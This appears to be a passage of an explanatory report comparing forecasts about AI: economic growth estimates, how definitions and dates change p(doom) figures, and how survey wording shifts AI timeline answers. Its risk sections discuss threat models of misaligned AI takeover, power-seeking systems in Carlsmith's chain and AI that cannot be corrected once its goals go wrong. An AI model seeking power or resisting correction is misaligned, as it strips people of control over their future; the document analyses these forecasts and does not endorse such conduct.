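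Acemoglu's formula, as he and the others use it, leaves out innovation. Aghion and Bunel exclude AI's effect on the production of ideas, and Arnon excludes both innovation and new products. The formula also relies on judgements about 2023 AI and on experiments with the tools of that time. It therefore estimates how much the economy would gain from using roughly that technology more widely, though Aghion and Bunel's and Arnon's versions make some allowance for lower costs.

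Models of explosive growth start from AI that can replace human labour in general. In an ordinary economy, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, this limit disappears. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $60 of goods a year, their owners spend $20 of that on new machines, and $5 worth of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15 per cent a year and output grows with it, even if nobody invents anything.

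If AI also does research, growth can speed up. A larger economy runs more AI researchers, who find ways to get more output from each machine, which makes the economy larger still. Suppose output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These times add up to 40 years, so output would grow without limit as year 40 approached. Something would stop it first, such as a shortage of energy or materials, but growth could become very fast before then.

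According to Karger and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review theoretical models in which AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) collect the arguments for and against explosive growth and put its probability by 2100 at about 50 per cent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

The two largest figures in Cunningham's list depend on similar conditions. Korinek and Suh get growth of 18 per cent a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. In the same scenario, wages fall by about 85 per cent. They also model a scenario in which some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Epoch AI's model gives growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 with its standard settings, but Ege Erdil, who led the work, does not expect growth that fast within ten years. Cunningham lists both figures as additions to growth, although they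 seem to be total growth rates, but the difference of two or three points hardly matters at this scale.

So Acemoglu's 0.07 and Epoch AI's 30 points are answers to different questions. A person could believe both that the AI of 2023 will add very little to growth and that AI able to do every job would add a great deal. They would still have to estimate how likely the second kind of AI is, and by when.

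### A survey with shared scenarios

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI, in order to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

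Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days.

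In the scenarios, a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

The median economist's forecast for GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 is 2.5 per cent a year unconditionally and 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. The table shows the medians for 2045 to 2049, with the employees and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

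| Group | Unconditional growth | Growth in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

None of these figures is an estimate of what AI adds to growth, which depends on the baseline chosen. For 2025 to 2029, economists expect growth of 2.0 per cent a year in the slow scenario and 1.3 points more in the rapid scenario. The rapid scenario is only 0.8 points above their unconditional forecast, because that forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress.

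The estimated effect of AI on work also depends on the baseline. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. In the slow scenario it falls to 59.2 per cent, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points to AI. This is 60 per cent of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 11 million people, which they round to "roughly half" and 10 million. Measured against the unconditional forecast of 58.3 per cent, the difference is 3.3 points, or about 9 million people. Both baselines already include some AI, since even in the slow scenario it can do a good deal of programming.

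Economists expected only moderate growth even with very capable AI, most often because new technologies take decades to spread. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But they were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about their other forecasts. The median economist's 80 per cent range for growth in the late 2040s in that scenario runs from 1 to 7 per cent.

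### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance, or spread, of economists' forecasts into four parts.

They first fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled these distributions. The total variance of the pool is the average variance within scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' averages:

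$$\text{Var}(\text{growth}) = E[\text{Var}(\text{growth} \mid \text{scenario})] + \text{Var}(E[\text{growth} \mid \text{scenario}]).$$

They then split each term into a part from individual economists' uncertainty and a part from differences between economists. The results for GDP growth up to 2030 are as follows.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
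| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about the scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about growth within a given scenario, which accounts for more than 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI progress. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 39.7 per cent of the spread and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2 per cent.

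The ratio exaggerates the contrast, however. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Economists disagree most about how likely these two scenarios are. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario runs from 17 to 60 per cent, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for the rapid one. If two economists' growth forecasts differ because one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, the calculation counts this as a difference within a scenario.

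The published medians and quartiles allow a rough check with all three scenarios kept separate. If two economists both expect growth of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but one gives the scenarios probabilities of 60, 33 and 7 per cent and the other gives 17, 63 and 20 per cent, their average forecasts are 2.3 and 2.6 per cent, a difference of about 0.35 points before rounding. Those probabilities are near opposite ends of the range for the middle half of economists. If two economists instead agree on the probabilities but are at the lower and upper quartiles for growth in every scenario, their forecasts are 2.0 and 2.9 per cent, a difference of nearly 0.9 points. Disagreement about growth within scenarios therefore still matters more than disagreement about their probabilities, by a factor of about two and a half, or six when measured as variance. This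 supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion, but with a much smaller margin.

Forecasts for the same scenario differ partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Two economists may agree that rapid progress would add 1.3 percentage points to growth and still give different forecasts because they disagree about immigration or trade wars. At least some of the disagreement does seem to be about AI, because the middle half of forecasts spans 0.7 points in the slow scenario and 1.6 points in the rapid one.

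Karger and colleagues also used a different set of forecasts from Cunningham. They measured disagreement among economists, whose forecasts are mostly close together, while Cunningham compared published forecasts, including models that assume full automation. Those models assume far more capable AI than the low estimates do, so Cunningham is largely right that assumptions about capability explain the gap between them. But Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ almost tenfold, even though neither assumes AI far more capable than today's. That gap comes from how they define exposure and which studies they use.

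The rapid scenario is a harder case for Cunningham. It describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks, including research, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent twenty years later, compared with 18 per cent or more in the models of full automation. The difference between "most" tasks and all tasks could explain part of this gap. Suppose each product takes an hour of work, and machines take over 54 minutes of it at no cost. If people then spend all their time on the remaining six minutes, they can produce at most ten times as much. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold increase is still growth of about 12 per cent a year. Economists who expect 3.5 per cent must therefore also believe that adoption will be slow or that something other than labour will limit production.

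Some respondents may also not have fully imagined the scenario. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Karger and colleagues suspect that the historical data in the survey may have anchored respondents to past growth rates. They also report that respondents who departed from the scenario's wording usually imagined slower progress in robotics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore still be disagreement about AI. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the economists' written reasons are mostly about adoption, institutions and shortages, which would matter however capable AI became.

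Replacing three inputs in Acemoglu's formula with Aghion and Bunel's values multiplies the estimated gain by 9.7, adding 0.61 percentage points a year. Treating the middle category of tasks as Arnon does roughly doubles Acemoglu's estimate but adds only 0.07 points. Reporting labour productivity instead of TFP multiplies a gain by about 1.5, which adds 0.3 points at the top of the OECD's 2024 range. Assuming rapid AI progress multiplies the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s by 1.4, adding one point.

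## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and by when?

Researchers and journalists often call the probability that AI leads to disaster "p(doom)", but they mean different disasters. Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the term typically refers to human extinction this century, though their formula also includes permanent disempowerment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* uses the term for any existential catastrophe. In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his figure at 5 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition of doom.

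### Outcomes from narrow to broad

Published estimates cover at least five outcomes. Hadshar gives figures for three: extinction, from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament; near-extinction, from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts; and the loss of humanity's long-term potential, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes an estimate for mass death from Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* quotes an estimate for disempowerment from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

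| Outcome | Estimate | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% (superforecasters) | AI will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" | 2100 |
| Near-extinction | 1.9% (Metaculus) | An AI failure "reduces the human population by >95%" | 2100 |
| Mass death | 20% (Christiano) | "most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI" | Ten years after powerful AI |
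| Disempowerment | 25% (Samotsvety) | "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" | 2100 |
| Lost potential | 10% (Ord) | "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" by unaligned AI | 2120 |

"APS" describes AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. Samotsvety's forecasters therefore exclude any disaster that happens before such AI exists.

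The estimates don't rise steadily down the table, because different people made them. Ord's 10 per cent for the broadest outcome is half of Christiano's 20 per cent for mass death. Definitions can't explain every gap. Hadshar also lists an estimate of 0.0005 per cent by Fodor, with the same definition and end year as Ord's.

The effect of the definition is clearer when one person answers several questions. Christiano puts the chance that most humans die at 20 per cent, the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way at either 46 or 55 per cent, depending on the source. The broadest definition more than doubles his answer, although his beliefs about AI are the same throughout.

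Some definitions don't fit into this order. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. That would include an engineered plague that killed a billion people, even if civilisation recovered within decades, but not a permanent, bloodless AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, so mass unemployment could qualify.

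Estimates also differ in which causes they include. Ord's figure covers unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, so it excludes harm done by people using obedient AI. Growiec and Prettner also focus on AI takeover and exclude accidents and deliberate misuse. Other estimates include any disaster in which AI plays a part, which could eventually mean almost any war or pandemic.

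### Lists of famous people's numbers

Grey and Segerie reproduce a typical list of p(doom) figures, from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0 per cent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent. They warn that many of the people listed give no time frame and that the meaning of "doom" varies.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as giving a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Bengio based this figure partly on an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity. His estimate therefore includes misuse and allows for the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within the decade.

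Dario Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This wording specifies no death toll or date. It might cover extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a decade-long crisis.

Grey and Segerie list an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, while Growiec and Prettner give his estimate as about 50 per cent. In a 2024 session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Hinton said his own impression was more than 50 per cent, but he gave 10 to 20 per cent once he took other people's opinions into account.

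The 50 per cent listed for Holden Karnofsky looks like the midpoint of a range and may not be an estimate he made. In 2022 Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered what would happen if transformative AI arrived soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner put the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent in the same column as Amodei's figure, which is 26 to 66 times as high. But the superforecasters' figure counts only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the ratio is a poor measure of how far apart they and Amodei are. Similarly, Grey and Segerie call the average answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers an "extinction risk", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

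### What has to happen first

Many estimates assume that something else has already happened, most often that somebody has built very advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how much such assumptions matter, because he split the path to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar lists the first four:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65 per cent).
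2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and have a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 = 13.5\%.$$

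Carlsmith's final estimate is a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The remaining steps, from large-scale damage to a permanent catastrophe, must therefore have a combined probability of about 37 per cent. The conditional risk is the 5 per cent divided by the combined probability of the steps one assumes will happen.

| What one assumes | Risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
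|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| APS systems are feasible | 8% |
| There are also strong incentives to build them | 10% |
| Safe systems are also much harder to build | 24% |
| Some systems also do large-scale damage | 37% |

All five numbers describe the same beliefs. If Carlsmith had said 37 per cent in an interview and a journalist had left out the assumptions, he would have seemed far more worried than someone who said 10 per cent with no assumptions.

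The 13.5 per cent is also easy to misread. Hadshar's table rounds it to 14 per cent and puts it in the row for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The actual wording, given in a footnote, refers to a trillion dollars of damage, which is a much lower threshold than 800 million deaths.

Splitting an estimate into steps shows where people disagree, but it can also bias the result. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps and answers 50 per cent for each will get 12.5 per cent from three steps and 1.6 per cent from six.

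Growiec and Prettner use a shorter chain. In their formula, *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Given that, *p*₂ is the probability that it takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and *p*₄ that AI with good goals at first cannot be corrected when they later go wrong. After a takeover, people avoid doom only if the AI's goals are good and it can be corrected, so the formula amounts to

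$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\right].$$

Two of their invented examples show that the formula can give nearly the same p(doom) for two people who disagree about how dangerous transformative AI would be. Setting all four probabilities to 50 per cent gives a p(doom) of 19 per cent, and setting them to 100, 30, 30 and 50 per cent gives 20 per cent. But if transformative AI does arrive, the risk is 38 per cent in the first example and still 20 per cent in the second.

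Estimates can also depend on what forecasters assume people will do about the risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk under two assumptions. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the risks. With practical safety measures in place, only five risks remain above 10 per cent. A p(doom) given without saying how much safety work it assumes could refer to either case, or could include a forecast of which one will happen.

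### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided many of these problems by fixing the events and dates in advance. The results appear in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other fields. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later debated with the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

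Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts for dates after 2030, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this reciprocal measure, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the lower figure is better because, as Hadshar points out, superforecasters did well mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

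The tournament's thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are both hard to meet. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* estimates that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20 per cent of the world's population. Neither would count as a catastrophe, because the deaths took decades. For extinction to count, 99.99994 per cent of today's eight billion people would have to die. One team of forecasters noted that uncontacted tribes have about 10,000 members, twice as many survivors as the definition allows. An AI that killed everybody else would therefore not have caused extinction.

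The median estimate for catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts, compared with 0.38 and 3 per cent for extinction. Lowering the threshold from near-total death to the death of a tenth of humanity multiplies the superforecasters' figure by 5.6 and the experts' by four. Neither question covers a takeover that leaves most people alive, so the tournament has no figure for existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. That figure could be higher than the other two.

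The experts' medians come from only about 30 people. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that he met no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only some of the participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. These questions covered topics such as AI test scores and renewable energy, and doing well on them may have little to do with judging the risk of extinction.

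After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent in the tournament to 1 per cent under this assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' estimate "more than quadruple[d]".

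But the wording also changed, from extinction caused by AI in the tournament question to extinction from any cause in the later one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament medians for extinction from any cause, without assuming AGI, were also 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for experts. Participants who took the later question literally may have given a higher answer because it covered more causes, not because it assumed AGI.

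### From 2100 back to 2030

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 0.0001 per cent by 2030 and 0.38 per cent by 2100. The second estimate is 3,800 times the first, though it covers a period only about ten times as long.

The simplest way to convert a risk from one period to another is to assume that it is the same every year. Let *h* be the hazard, the yearly chance of the event if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is about 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is close to *e* to the power of −*hT*. The probability that the event happens within *T* years is therefore

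$$P = 1 - e^{-hT}.$$

From the tournament to 2100 is 78 years. A risk of 0.38 per cent over that time implies a hazard of

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.0038)}{78} \approx 0.005\% \text{ a year.}$$

At this hazard, the risk over the eight years to 2030 is about 0.04 per cent, roughly 400 times the superforecasters' actual forecast. The next table shows the same conversion for all four of the tournament's AI forecasts, using each group's median for 2100.

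| Forecast | 2030: actual | 2030: converted | 2050: actual | 2050: converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 0.31% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.22% | 0.73% | 0.77% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 1.3% | 5% | 4.5% |

The formula works surprisingly well for 2050 in three of the four cases, but it overstates the 2030 risk in all four, by a factor of 4 to 400. In 2022, both groups evidently thought that for some years AI would not be dangerous enough to kill so many people.

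The superforecasters' medians imply that the yearly risk of extinction is almost five times as high after 2050 as between 2030 and 2050, while the experts' medians imply that it peaks before 2050 and then falls by about a third. Comparing the two groups only by their figures for 2100 hides this difference.

A constant hazard suits events such as asteroid strikes, which are about equally likely every year. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) distinguishes these from risks that depend on a one-time event, such as the invention of a particular technology. For AI, the probability of disaster by a given date could then be the chance that somebody has built the dangerous system by that date, multiplied by the chance that the system causes disaster. Suppose the chance of building it is 5 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2100, and the chance that it causes disaster is 0.5 per cent.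 The risk is then 0.025 per cent by 2030 and 0.375 per cent by 2100, which is 15 times as high.

Even this version can't easily produce a factor of 3,800. The chance of building the system by 2100 is at most 100 per cent, so a factor that large would require the chance of building it by 2030 to be below 0.03 per cent. The superforecasters more likely expected a delay between the first such system and extinction, or thought that early systems would be less dangerous. Their 2030 figure may also be imprecise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

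Longer horizons cause similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The group worried about AI put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. If an AI took over but ran a booming economy and kept a few million people alive, the outcome would not count.

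Karger reports that the same two groups also considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, including ones where the population falls by at least half and human wellbeing drops sharply. The worried group gave 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed constant, their figures for 2100 would rise to about 94 per cent and 1.5 per cent over 1,000 years. The worried group seems to have expected most of the danger to pass if humanity survives this century. The sceptics' answer is 250 times their figure for 2100, but because the period and the outcomes both changed, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

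### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The date of a forecast matters too. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus users' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent between summer 2022 and summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tournament figures may therefore be a poor guide to what similar people believe now.

Among newer estimates, those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* come closest to using the tournament's definition of catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of experts about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The panel also considered much smaller disasters. Saeri and colleagues collected their estimates in late 2025, and Growiec and Prettner report Metaculus figures from March 2026.

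| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (panel experts) | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None |
| 21.5% (Saeri and colleagues) | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | Late 2030 | No new safety measures |
| 10% (panel experts) | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
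| 2% (panel experts) | The same | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 |
| About 3% (Metaculus) | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | None |

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, without giving a date. Hubinger's figure is lower, but it is for a worse outcome within a set period, so he could easily be the more worried of the two.

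These studies use "catastrophic" for very different events. For 2030, the panel's median expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues' estimate for almost the same date is 21.5 per cent, or 21 to 270 times as high. Their financial threshold of $100 billion probably explains much of the gap. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so five such years would exceed the threshold, although AI is responsible for only some of this crime. The 21.5 per cent is also an average, which a few high answers can raise, while the panel's figures are medians.

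Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. An expert picturing authoritarian rule and another picturing a costly series of cyberattacks could both have called the outcome catastrophic. A newspaper could accurately report that experts see a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and most readers would probably imagine something much worse than $100 billion in losses.

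The panel's forecasts also show how a condition can change the timing of a risk. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the risk at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. At a constant hazard, a 10 per cent risk by 2100 would mean only about 0.6 per cent by 2030. The constant-hazard formula overstated the near-term risk in the 2022 forecasts but understates it here, because an expert who assumes rapid progress expects much of the danger to come early.

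The panel's experts also disagreed about causes. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some gave a higher share because they expect AI to be involved in nearly every route to disaster. Others counted nuclear war and pandemics as separate risks. Two people could therefore expect the same war but disagree about whether it would count as an AI catastrophe.

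The superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI is 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. If the outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity instead of near-total extinction, their figure for 2100 is 5.6 times as high, an increase of 1.75 percentage points. Christiano's estimate more than doubles, rising by at least 26 points, when the outcome changes from mass death to an irreversibly damaged future. Assuming that APS systems are feasible multiplies Carlsmith's estimate by 1.5, adding about 3 points. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress multiplies the 2026 panel's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 by five, adding 8 points.

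## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

AI researchers' forecasts can differ by decades between two wordings of nearly the same question, and one change of format lowered the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 600,000. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should have similar beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the wording.

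Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 5 per cent extinction figure that Kauk reports comes from this survey. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part. The survey took around 16 minutes, which left little time to check one answer against another. The full results appeared in a journal in 2025 but record what researchers thought in 2023.

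### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another group when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

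| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The occupation date is 69 years later than the task date, although it should probably be no later. Occupations consist of tasks, as the job studies assume, and coordinating those tasks, if a job requires it, is a task too. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the task date moved 13 years closer, which is about a fifth of the difference made by asking about occupations instead of tasks.

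Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but suggest that it may be a pure framing effect or that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also differed in two other ways.

Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group may therefore have allowed for wars and other disasters, which would make their date later. But this can't easily account for 69 years. The task forecast is close to what one would get from a constant yearly chance of just under 3 per cent, which gives 50 per cent after 24 years. Suppose there is also a probability *d* that a disaster stops AI research for good at the outset. To move the 50 per cent date to 2116, which is 93 years after the survey, *d* has to satisfy

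$$(1-d)\left(1-2^{-93/24}\right)=50\%,$$

which gives about 46 per cent. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about science. Even if they were, the date for a 10 per cent chance would move only from 2027 to about 2030, and the occupation group said 2037.

The two groups also differed in what they were asked first. The occupation group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. But before being asked about the last occupation, the group had already given later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than the other group gave for every task. So thinking about whole jobs seems to be enough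 to make people give later dates. Perhaps people imagine "every task" as a list of short, self-contained exercises, but think of a surgeon as a person with years of training and responsibility for patients.

Some readers attribute the gap to deployment, even though the survey question told respondents to ignore it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have mistakenly counted deployment too, which would help to explain their late dates.

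### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years (10, 20 and 40 for the task milestone). Either way, each person gave three points linking a year to a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves.

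People asked for a year gave the task milestone a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, by 2040, while people asked for a probability reached 50 per cent only after 34 years, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, which were almost equal in size. If everyone had been asked in the same form, the headline date would have been either seven years earlier or ten years later.

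The gap looks different when expressed as probabilities over the same period. If the yearly chance is constant, the group that sees a 50 per cent chance of reaching the milestone within 17 years would put the chance within 20 years at 56 per cent. The group that sees a 50 per cent chance within 34 years would put it at 33 per cent.

The cause is unclear. People asked for the year when the chance reaches 50 per cent have to accept that it will, and may look for a plausible date, whereas people asked about the next ten years can say the event is unlikely. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one survey.

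The survey's respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it, which gives a third way to calculate a date. If progress continued at a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 17 years from the respondents who named a year, but it only weakly supports their estimate, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do every task.

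Changes between surveys are more reliable than the forecast dates. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the pooled 2022 forecast implied, so opinion had moved towards earlier dates whichever form of the question one prefers.

### Milestone dates from 2026

A newer survey of researchers would be more useful than further analysis of the 2023 one, because AI has changed a great deal since then. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

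Smaller groups have published newer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that its standing panel made in April and May. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, updates its forecasts every few months. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a median date for an "automated coder" in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, gives a forecast for AI that can do AI research.

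| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
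| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down |

News reports might call any of these "human-level AI". The automated coder has to be good at one kind of work, while the panel's AI has to be good at law, accounting, teaching and every other desk job. A forecaster could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050 without contradiction.

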